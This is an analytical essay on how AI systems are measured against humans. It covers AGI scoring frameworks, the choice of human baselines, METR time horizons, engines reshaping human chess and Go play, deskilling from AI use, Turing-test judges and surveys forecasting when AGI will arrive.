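| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hardly any person could have that profile, because a person has to remember earlier lessons to learn calculus. An examiner could therefore safely infer from people's mathematics results that they can retain what they are taught. GPT-5 learned its mathematics during training, so its result doesn't imply that it will remember tomorrow what a user tells it today.

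Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such gaps are easy to miss because developers work around them. A company can put a set of documents into a model's input each time, so that it seems to remember them. This takes a lot of computation, and they expect it to fail on work that builds up over weeks.

These scores date from October 2025, when Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. A newer model needs a new assessment, and the result depends partly on who does the grading. The framework describes tasks but has no fixed exam, and people are meant to grade systems themselves with the best tests available at the time. A rise in scores from one year to the next could therefore come from a better model, an easier test or a more generous grader.

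Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a "well-educated adult", but a typical well-educated adult would probably score below 100% on their scale. They explain that 100% stands for somebody highly proficient in every area, which is more than a college degree implies. A historian who hasn't solved an integral since school would lose marks for mathematics, and many graduates couldn't describe the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, which is one of the sample questions.

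Burnell and colleagues say that earlier frameworks, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. They propose reporting a system's percentile in each of their ten faculties as a profile, without adding the percentiles up. So far they have published only hypothetical profiles, and they say that good tests are scarce for learning, attention, social understanding and knowledge of one's own thinking.

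Percentiles in ten faculties are harder to interpret than a percentile in one. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median in all ten as matching at least half of the people in the sample, but far fewer than half of people are above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be (½ to the tenth power). If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, one in eleven would be. A machine that reached this mark would have a more even set of abilities than almost anyone in the sample.

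### How much should a zero count?

An average lets a strength make up for a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves point out that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory at all, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and replaces the average with a measure that penalises uneven profiles:

score = (average of *s*^*p*)^(1/*p*)

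Here *s* is the score in each area, and *p* sets how much a strength can make up for a weakness. With *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and *p* = −1 gives the harmonic mean. Low scores pull both of these down more than they do the ordinary average. If a system scores 90% in one area and 10% in another, its ordinary average is 50%, its geometric mean 30% and its harmonic mean 18%. A system that scores 50% in both areas gets 50% on all three.

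Fourati averages the results for every *p* between −1 and 1. GPT-5 then falls from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. (The starting figure for GPT-5 is a point higher than the one in the table of ten areas.)

The objection to the plain average is sound, but 24% isn't much more meaningful than 58%, because the final score depends on a number that Fourati chose for convenience. GPT-5's zero for storing memories would make its geometric mean zero however good it was at everything else. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with 1% instead would give about 39% for the same model.

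The measure also gives strange results for people. A blind professor would score close to zero for vision, and so have a far lower "general intelligence" than a sighted person with modest marks in everything. Fourati argues that very uneven abilities usually come with serious difficulties in people's lives. That is true of Molaison, who needed care all his life, but not of the professor. How much a missing ability matters depends on what a person needs to do and what help is available, and no formula for combining marks can determine that.

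### Which people, again

Researchers often compare AI with people without choosing the people carefully. In 2025, Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. The common faults are small samples, samples of whoever was easy to recruit, different questions for people and machines, and no estimate of uncertainty. The review is one of the main sources for *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), by Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, including Wei.

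Whether a model counts as above or below human level can depend on which people it is compared with. David Rein and colleagues wrote GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and tested it on people who had doctorates or were studying for them. Experts in the relevant field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, even after spending more than half an hour on each question with unrestricted use of the web. A model that scored 50% would do much better than the people from other fields but much worse than the experts, and both groups are far more educated than the average adult.

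METR uses working time as its human reference. It records how long people take to finish tasks and then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

In this formula, *t* is the time a person needs and *b* is how quickly the model's chances of success drop as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the length of task that the model completes half the time. If *h* is four hours and *b* is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour one. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

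Romero and colleagues think hours are a more meaningful unit than percentages on a benchmark, but they point out that the hours were measured on a very specific group. METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and used only their successful attempts. Even within this group, familiarity with the code makes a large difference. When METR gave its contractors real problems from its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor eight hours might therefore take a maintainer about 30 to 90 minutes.

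Most adults today couldn't finish METR's longer tasks however long they had, and nobody in 1926 could have. METR's scale is stable as long as it keeps the same tasks and recorded times, but "a 16-hour task" means one that takes 16 hours for a programmer of the 2020s who is new to the project.

### A ruler made from everybody

Romero and colleagues try to solve the problem of the sample by using the whole population of the world. They measure how difficult a question is by the share of people who could answer it, *p*, and turn this into a level:

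*L* = −log_*B*(*p*)

The base *B* sets how much rarer success becomes with each level. If *B* is 10, a question that everybody can answer is at level 0, a question for one person in ten is at level 1, and a question for one in a hundred is at level 2. (One equation in the paper adds half a level to every question, which leaves the distances between questions unchanged.)

Romero and colleagues first collected questions for which the share of correct answers was already known. They then had a language model rate how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, from 0 to 5 or more, using written descriptions of each level from an earlier project. Next, language models estimated how many people worldwide would answer correctly. Finally, Romero and colleagues compared the ratings with these estimates to find a separate base for each ability.

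The questions come from five sources. PISA tests 15-year-olds in dozens of countries, and TIMSS tests younger pupils in mathematics and science. ICAR is a free set of reasoning tests that people take online. One ICAR sample has nearly 97,000 people, with an average age of 26. Most were students, and about three-quarters lived in the United States. UK Biobank gave a two-minute reasoning test to more than 168,000 middle-aged and older British adults. ReliabilityBench has answers from 189 people in Britain and the United States.

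None of these samples resembles the world's population, so language models have to estimate how that population would perform. In one case, the models read a PISA question about calculating a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, which 19% of pupils had answered correctly. They then had to estimate the chance that a random person in the world in 2025 would get it right, taking into account age, health, schooling and how much people forget after they leave school.

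The same task can have different levels at different dates. Suppose 2% of the world's adults, or one in 50, can solve a written puzzle today. With a base of 10, its level is 1.70. Suppose also that only people who can read can solve it, and that the share of readers who can solve it has never changed. UNESCO puts adult literacy at about 87%, so about 2.3% of readers can solve the puzzle (0.02 ÷ 0.87). In 1820, only about 12% of adults could read, according to estimates published by Our World in Data. About 0.28% of adults (0.12 × 0.023), or one in 360, could have solved the puzzle then, which puts it at level 2.56.

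### Asking a language model about the world

Nobody has tested a random sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues checked the method on a smaller problem. They told five language models how one group, such as the younger test-takers or the pupils of one country, had done on a question, and asked how everyone in the data set had done.

This worked well on ICAR, where the estimates were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for assuming that everybody did as well as the group. On TIMSS, the models were off by 12 to 16 points and the simple assumption by 13. The simple assumption was better at predicting which questions were harder, and its correlation with the true results was 0.83, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for the models. The adjustment made the TIMSS estimates worse for most of the five models.

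The errors also vary systematically by country. In a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, the correlation between estimates and results was about 0.59. In another group, which included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, it was 0.02, so the estimates were practically useless for ranking questions. Romero and colleagues present this as a first measure of "cultural distance". A simpler interpretation is that the method works best for the countries covered most in language models' training data, and most of the world's people live elsewhere.

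The models' estimates for the whole world disagreed. On a small set of TIMSS estimates, those from DeepSeek v3.1 differed from the pupils' actual results by 9 points on average, and those from the other four models by 43 to 45. If half of the pupils answered a question correctly and all the models gave lower figures for the world, these differences would put DeepSeek's estimate at about 41% of people and the others' at about 6%. With a base of 10, the question would be at level 0.39 by DeepSeek's estimate and 1.22 by the others'. The choice of language model can therefore change a question's level almost as much as two centuries of rising literacy changed the level of the written puzzle.

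The fitted bases vary enormously. The last column of the table shows what each base would mean over five levels.

| Ability | Fitted base | Fewer people succeed five levels up, by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes) | 32 | 33 million |
| Attention and searching | 17 | 1.5 million |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 13,500 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 3,400 |
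| Forming concepts and learning | 3.2 | 320 |
| Atypicality (how unusual the task is) | 3.0 | 240 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 16 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 10 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 3 |

If the original scales had been comparable, every base would have been about the same. Instead, five levels of spatial reasoning separate a task most people can do from one that a third as many can do, while five levels of volume go far beyond what any of the five sources could have observed. Romero and colleagues conclude that the written descriptions of the levels need revising. Some of the bases also rest on little evidence. The study left out every question with a picture, so it measured spatial reasoning through text alone. For understanding other people's minds, the questions rated as harder were easier, probably because there were so few of them.

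### Is the human foot a good comparison?

Measuring people with a scale made from people's results looks circular, but Romero and colleagues compare it to measuring length. We could take the average human foot as our unit and use it to measure people's feet, as well as tables and roads. They add that the choice of unit doesn't matter much, as with the metre or the degree Celsius, provided everybody uses the same scale.

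The comparison avoids circularity only if its unit is fixed at a particular date. If each generation measured its own feet and called the average "one foot", feet would never appear to grow. France avoided this problem with the metre by making a platinum bar in 1799 that was supposed to be a ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. Later surveys showed that the bar was about 0.2 millimetres too short, but scientists kept its length as the metre and accepted that the distance was slightly more than ten million metres.

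Romero and colleagues could do the same, since they already specify the year 2025 in their question to the language models. They would have to keep the numbers as well as the method, because a newer model might give different estimates for the same year. They describe a population of all ages and states of health as "a moving target", and they hope to improve the scale with more data. Each time they did, they would have to keep the old version for comparisons over time.

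Even with a date, a population isn't a unit in the way a foot is, because changing the population can reverse the order of two measurements. The choice of date therefore matters much more than the choice between metres and feet. Switching from feet to metres changes every length by the same proportion, so the taller of two tables is still the taller. But suppose 1% of adults can solve a certain spoken riddle, both in 1820 and today, which puts it at level 2 on both dates. The written puzzle is easier than the riddle today, at level 1.70, but was harder in 1820, at 2.56. A machine that could solve only the puzzle would beat a machine that could solve only the riddle on the 1820 scale and lose to it on today's.

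A ruler measures a table as well as it measures a foot, but a scale based on human difficulty may not work as well for machines, because a question that is hard for people may be easy for a machine. Multiplying six-digit numbers mentally would rank very high on the scale, yet a calculator does it instantly. Romero and colleagues cite evidence that language models fail more often on questions that people find harder. Separate scales for separate abilities also help, because a machine may be far above people on one and below them on another. But whether human difficulty predicts machine difficulty has to be tested for each new kind of machine. Until then, a machine's success at level 3 in some ability shows that it solved a question few people can solve, but not that it can solve the easier ones.

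### Leaving people out of the formula

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure with no people in it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an environment is anything the agent can act in and receive rewards from, such as a game or a maze. Their formula adds up the agent's results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

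intelligence = sum of (2^−*K* × expected reward)

*K* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a program ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. The result would be the same in 1300 and in 2026, because the formula contains no reference population.

However, the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Suppose there are two environments, a maze and a guessing game. On computer A, the maze takes a 2-bit program and the game a 5-bit one, so their weights are ¼ and 1/32. On computer B, the lengths are swapped. An agent that gets full rewards in the maze and none in the game scores eight times as high as an agent that does the reverse on computer A, but only an eighth as high on computer B. The scores therefore depend on which reference machine someone chooses,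 much as scores on a human scale depend on the choice of reference population.

Mathematicians usually ignore this problem, because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length. The program's length limits how much *K* can change, but each bit of difference can double or halve a weight, and the program may be thousands of bits long. Jan Leike and Hutter himself concluded in 2015 that the measure is entirely subjective. They proved that a suitable choice of reference machine can place any agent that a computer could run near the top or bottom of the scale.

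In practice, nobody can calculate the score, or Chollet's. It would also give most of the weight to very simple environments, which have little to do with treating a patient or managing a farm. Legg later co-founded DeepMind and, with Burnell and others, proposed a test in 2026 that compares machines with a sample of adults.

Researchers could also rate AI systems against each other instead of against people, much as chess ratings depend on whom a player beats. Romero and colleagues reject a population of AI models as a reference because it changes so quickly. The average model of 2023 would score very poorly against the models of 2026.

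### "Superhuman adaptable intelligence"

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that human ability was always the wrong target. They think people seem general only because we can't see our own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary computers beat him easily, so by that standard even he is bad at chess.

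Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, meaning success in every possible environment. In their view, a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within those limits people can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. Both points can be true, and neither is enough to establish whether "human-level" is a usable benchmark. If people are specialised, a machine can still match them at what they specialise in, and "human-level" would describe it better than "general".

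Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. For example, if every string of zeros and ones is equally likely, a method that looks for patterns predicts the next digit no better than a coin toss. But Hernández-Orallo had pointed out years earlier that this assumption doesn't hold for real-world problems, where patterns are common and one method can be better than another overall. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't make the assumption either, since it gives simple environments more weight. Goldfeder and colleagues have a stronger argument when they say that, with limited computation, a system that concentrates on one task will often beat one that also has to do everything else.

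Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, which can learn to "exceed humans at any task humans can do" and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. This avoids the need for an endless list of tests, which is their main complaint about OpenAI's definition.

But their definition still refers to people. To check whether a machine can exceed humans at any human task, we need to know which humans, because the tasks people can do have changed since 1300. Learning speed is also ambiguous, because it can be measured by time or by amount of practice. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess and overtook the strongest existing program in about four hours, far faster than any child could learn to play well. But it played millions of games against itself in that time, far more than anyone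 could play in a lifetime, so it learned very slowly per game.

Goldfeder and colleagues could drop the comparison with humans and measure only how fast a system learns useful skills. They would then need to define "useful". They leave that to others, but mention economic value and agreement within society as possibilities. Both depend on the society, as the changing mix of paid work shows.

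## Do machines change the human performance they are compared with?

Chess players have recorded their games for centuries, and the rules have barely changed since the nineteenth century, so a modern program can grade moves from 1890 and from last week by the same standard. Few other human skills have left a record that researchers can re-score on a single scale.

*Life cycle patterns of cognitive performance over the long run* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) tracked the quality of chess play in more than 24,000 professional tournament games from 1890 to 2014, with over 1.6 million moves. The players were 20 world champions and 4,274 of their opponents, according to the World Economic Forum's *This study of 1.6 million chess moves found the age we hit* (2020). The researchers checked whether each player's move matched the one picked by a chess engine, a program that calculates the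 strongest move.

The science magazine Cosmos reports that the share of chess players' moves that matched the engine's rose from 44% early in the record to 52% by the 1990s and 60% by 2010. Players born later also played better than those born earlier had at the same age. The rise was steepest in the 1990s, when strong engines began to run on home computers, so engines probably helped cause the improvement that an engine was later used to measure.

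The rise in performance is good evidence about elite chess but weak evidence about how well people think in general, because modern professionals inherit a century of published games and opening theory and come from a much larger pool of serious players. *Better than our predecessors* (2020), a press release from Sunde's university, LMU, goes well beyond chess when it treats the results as evidence that people today handle demanding mental tasks better than people born a century ago.

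### Two ways to rate a chess player

The engine's grades are criterion-referenced, because a move gets the same mark however well everyone else plays. The usual chess rating, called Elo, is norm-referenced. It depends only on results against other rated players:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

A chess player whose Elo rating is 200 points above an opponent's should score about 76% against them. If all players improve equally, their expected scores and ratings don't change. Average Elo can therefore stay the same while skill rises, just as average IQ does. *Move-by-Move Dynamics of the Advantage in Chess Matches Reveals Population-Level Learning* reports that the average rating at chess Olympiads has stayed almost constant since 1970.

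If a better engine appears, researchers can regrade all the old games with it. But agreement with an engine is a good measure only if it means playing well. Players who train with engines may also pick up the engines' preferences between moves of nearly equal value, and would then match the engine more often without winning more. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) therefore also measured how much each move reduced a player's chance of winning. It analysed 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021, from games played by each year's top 20 players, top 20 juniors and top 20 seniors.

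In the study by Bilalić and colleagues, the top 20 chess players improved by only about 2% between 1995 and 2010, compared with more than 8% in the study by Strittmatter and colleagues. Bilalić and colleagues think the samples may explain the difference, since the earlier study covered only world champions and their opponents. Juniors improved suddenly around 1999. Top players showed no visible improvement from the stronger neural-network engines of the late 2010s. Even when researchers use the same standard throughout, the size of the improvement depends on which players they measure.

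### What Go players learned from AlphaGo

The board game Go has a clearer turning point. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, graded more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program that plays better than any human, and looked at the first 60 moves of each game:

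decision quality = 100 − (% chance of winning after KataGo's move − % chance of winning after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player's decision scores 97.

Decision quality stayed nearly flat for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Most moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points, measured by KataGo's estimate of the player's chance of winning. The move that first took a game into a previously unrecorded sequence improved by about 1.1 points. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 points per move would add up to about 18 points against an opponent who still played at the old standard.

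Players might have improved only by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked at moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Those moves improved too, as did moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position the players have never seen. These results are evidence against pure memorisation, although players could still have memorised local patterns that recur in new positions. Bilalić and colleagues describe a natural experiment in which Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly while their peers did.

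Some of what players learned had been unknown to any human. AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee was move 37 of the second game. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would play it at 1 in 10,000. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* treats that move as an example of knowledge only machines have. Once professionals had studied such moves, humans had that knowledge too.

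If the top players have improved as much as other professionals, a program that was only as strong as the best player of early 2016 would probably lose a match against the best player now.

Human progress hasn't closed the gap with the strongest machines, though. No human Go player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, compared with 5,185 for AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. A player rated 3,900 should win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. Learning from machines can change who is ahead only while humans and machines are close in strength, and in Go that period was very short.

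### Pencil, calculator, assistant

Go professionals may learn from programs but must play tournaments without them. Few workers face such a rule, so anyone who compares a machine with a worker has to decide which tools the worker may use.

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who feared that writing would make people forgetful. Today, nobody would judge a lawyer's ability without letting her read and take notes. Calculators became a normal aid much more recently. The SAT, an American university entrance test, first allowed them in 1994, and its mathematics scores then partly measured what pupils could do with a calculator.

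AI assistants can do a much larger part of the work. Bilalić and colleagues cite an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang in which professionals with ChatGPT finished their tasks in 40% less time and produced better work. Suppose a report takes a professional 30 minutes alone and 18 minutes with ChatGPT. An automatic system that writes an equally good report in 24 minutes is faster than the unaided professional but slower than the aided one.

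Letting people use the machine under test partly defeats the purpose of the comparison. They could always copy its answers, so it could never do better than people who used it sensibly. Real users often do worse because they overrule correct answers and accept wrong ones. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors diagnosed written cases about equally well with and without GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors working without it.

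The order can also change quickly. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, largely because they were good at directing the programs. Engines have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little.

### Developers who won't work without AI

Researchers who use unaided people as the standard still have to find people who will work without AI. Fortune reported that in early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced software developers and had them do some of their own tasks with AI and some without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. A larger follow-up began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Developers submitted tasks they wanted to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

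By then, many developers didn't want to work without AI. One compared working "the old fashioned way" to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those METR surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Another developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI.

This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has five tasks that take 10 hours each with or without AI, and five that take 20 hours each without it but 2 with it. AI cuts the total for all ten tasks from 150 hours to 60. If the developer submits only the first five, the experiment will show no benefit.

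On the tasks METR did receive, developers from the first study were 18% faster with AI, with a plausible range from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were 4% faster, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR considers these figures very weak evidence for how much AI speeds people up. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably kept some developers away, but METR thinks higher expectations of AI mattered more.

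METR was studying productivity, but an unaided human baseline for testing machines also requires volunteers who will work without AI. If the keenest users of AI refuse, these baselines will increasingly come from the professionals who use AI least.

Online workers present a different problem because they may use AI without telling anyone. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West paid 44 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. The researchers estimated from keystrokes and the style of the summaries that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. A later study cut the use of language models by about half by asking workers not to use them and making it harder to copy and paste.

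Hidden AI use pulls the human baseline towards the machine's score:

measured baseline = (1 − *c*) × people's score + *c* × machine's score

where *c* is the share of answers that come from a machine. If people score 60%, the machine scores 90% and a third of the "human" answers are really the machine's, the measured baseline is 70%. The machine's lead then appears to be 20 points when it is really 30.

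AI-generated survey answers are getting harder to detect. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI survey-taker that passed 99.8% of the checks researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents.

### Do people lose the skills they hand over?

If people stop practising a skill, they may get worse at doing it unaided, and a machine could become "better than humans" without improving. The most direct evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that, in examinations done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. A system that always found them in 25% of similar patients would have been worse than the unaided doctors at first and better a few months later.

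The doctors may have lost practice at looking carefully, but nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random. The patients or the doctors' workload could also have changed.

A randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school pupils provides stronger evidence about learning. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, report that pupils with unrestricted GPT-4 did about 48% better on mathematics practice problems. In a later exam without AI, they scored 17% below pupils who had never had access to it. Other pupils used a version of GPT-4 with safeguards that made it act as a tutor. They gained even more during practice and had no significant deficit in the exam.

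In 2003, Aimee Ellington combined 54 studies of calculator use in schools and found that calculators didn't hinder pupils' mathematical skills, even when pupils took tests without them. In chess and Go, unaided players improved after training with much stronger machines. Unrestricted GPT-4 has a different effect, probably because pupils can let it do the exercise, while chess players and pupils with a tutor still have to find the answer themselves.

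Nobody knows how large these effects become over many years. Jolakoski and colleagues built a mathematical model in which AI can raise people's reasoning and knowledge, lower both, or raise one and lower the other. They chose the strength of AI's influence instead of estimating it from data, so the model shows what could follow from various assumptions. They know of no study that has followed people's abilities through several years of sustained AI use.

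### Judges learn too

In Turing's game, the interrogators can change as well as the players. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a machine and then decide which was the person. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a particular human character. They chose GPT-4o, which was given no such character, 21% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23%.

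ELIZA is far less capable than GPT-4o, but it lacks the helpful, wordy style of modern language models. Jones and Bergen suggested in an earlier study that interrogators now look for this style. In the 2025 games, interrogators did best when they said something strange or tried to make a language model ignore its instructions, using well-known tricks that no interrogator could have known in 1950.

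Practice helps people to recognise AI writing. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer found in 2025 that the majority vote of five people who often wrote with language models was wrong about only one of 300 articles. People who rarely used such models did little better than chance. Practice may help less in conversation. Familiarity with language models didn't predict how well interrogators did in Jones and Bergen's earlier study, and a five-minute chat contains much less text than an article.

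Turing specified an "average interrogator" but not the period the interrogator should come from. A program that fooled most people in 2022 might, unchanged, fail against people who have since spent years talking to chatbots.

### Freezing the baseline

Researchers could avoid these changes by using only human results from before AI became widespread. The standard for passing would then not shift when Go players learn from AlphaGo or doctors lose practice.

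Measuring how machines change human performance works best in chess and Go, where a record of every move survives and a program can grade each one. For most work, only the finished product survives, often without a record of how long it took or which tools the worker used. Researchers also have to replace test tasks when the answers get into AI training data, and they would then need new human results from people who now have access to AI.

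Machines also began to help people at different times in different fields, so no single date works as a cutoff for unaided human performance. The cutoff would be around the mid-1990s for chess, 2016 for Go, and late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, for much office writing. Programmers in 2020 already had search engines and software that completed lines of code. By 2025, the year the Forecasting Research Institute chose for its comparison, many professionals were using AI.

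A frozen baseline therefore ties the benchmark to a date, which is enough to measure how far machines have progressed since then. But an employer can't use it to decide whether to buy a machine or hire a person, because today's applicants have today's tools. A coding system could outperform every programmer of 2020 and still be a poor replacement for a programmer who uses it.

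## How much do forecasts depend on which humans are meant?

In December 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines would be able to do every occupation. The survey results, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, gave a 50% chance by 2042 for tasks and by 2098 for occupations.

Those dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. "Every task" also includes things nobody does for a living, so if anything it should take longer. Yet researchers have expected it decades earlier in every round of the survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers in 2022 expected machines to be able to do every task by 2060 and every occupation by 2164, while those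 in 2023 expected 2047 and 2116. The gap has shrunk from 104 years to 69 and now to 56.

An unspecified reference population can't easily explain the difference between the answers to the two questions, because both compare machines with "human workers". For both, respondents are also told to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, and to consider what is feasible rather than what companies will adopt. Different kinds of researcher are unlikely to have answered each question, since the survey assigns people to questions at random, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

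Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they list several differences between the questions. Before the occupation question, researchers had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job likely to be among the last that machines could do. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Only the task question asked them to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some may have pictured physical work only when they read "occupation", or assumed, despite the instructions, that the date depended on employers adopting the machines.

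Respondents' choice of comparison human could still have affected their forecasts. Someone who has just thought about surgery may compare the machine with a good surgeon, while someone asked about "tasks" may imagine an ordinary worker. We can't tell from the survey whether this happened.

Forecasts also depend heavily on the form of the question, even when the people, tasks and costs it describes stay the same. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents how likely a milestone is within 10, 20 and 50 years. It asks the others how many years it will take until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In 2023, the first group's answers put machines that can do every task 34 years away, compared with 17 years for the second group.

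The published dates also depend on statistical choices. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers and then averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement.

### From 2027 to 2098

Other forecasts specify different people. Metaculus, a website that scores users' predictions for accuracy, has two long-running questions about AGI. The one on "weakly general" AI requires one system to pass four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass. The system must hold a convincing conversation, resolve ambiguous sentences, match the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics and learn an old Atari game from less than 100 hours of play. The question on the "first general" AI uses tests that at least some humans can pass, including a two-hour Turing test, exams in dozens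 of subjects, programming problems and the assembly of a model car.

The Forecasting Research Institute sets its bar for AGI at the 90th-percentile professional. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on grading AGI predictions, reports that the institute's panel answered in April and May 2026 and that its experts' median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses the most demanding human comparison. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

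| Forecast | People the machine has to match or beat | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | The world's best AI researchers, without AI | Likely during 2027 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general", July 2026 | A typical college-educated person | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general", July 2026 | At least some humans | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, every task, December 2024 | Human workers | 2042 |
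| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | The 90th-percentile professional in each occupation | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation, December 2024 | Human workers | 2098 |

The choice of people does not seem to be the main influence on the dates, because the forecast with the earliest date in the table uses the people who are hardest to match. Its date is earlier because the AI Futures Project asks about a single profession, while the Forecasting Research Institute asks about every office job. The two Metaculus questions mention different people, but one of them also requires a robot.

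Forecasts also depend on who is forecasting. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults and staff at Anthropic. 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Both groups answered the same question, so its wording can't explain the difference. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the AI Impacts survey, because their employers publish less than they used to. If those researchers are as optimistic as Anthropic's staff, a more representative sample would have given earlier dates.

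Sacher and colleagues also asked people about their own jobs. Only 5% of American workers thought that by 2030 AI could do at least four-fifths of their current work, while more than half of the Anthropic staff thought so. This time the reference population changed along with the respondents, because each person was judging their own kind of work, such as programming or nursing. The gap may therefore come partly from differences between the jobs and partly from the staff's greater optimism.

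### Changing only the people

No published survey seems to have asked the same question while changing only the group of people machines are compared with. AI Impacts could do this fairly easily, since it already assigns researchers to different versions of a question. It could ask a third of them when a machine will beat the median adult at a fixed list of tasks, a third when one will beat the median professional, and a third when one will beat the best person alive.

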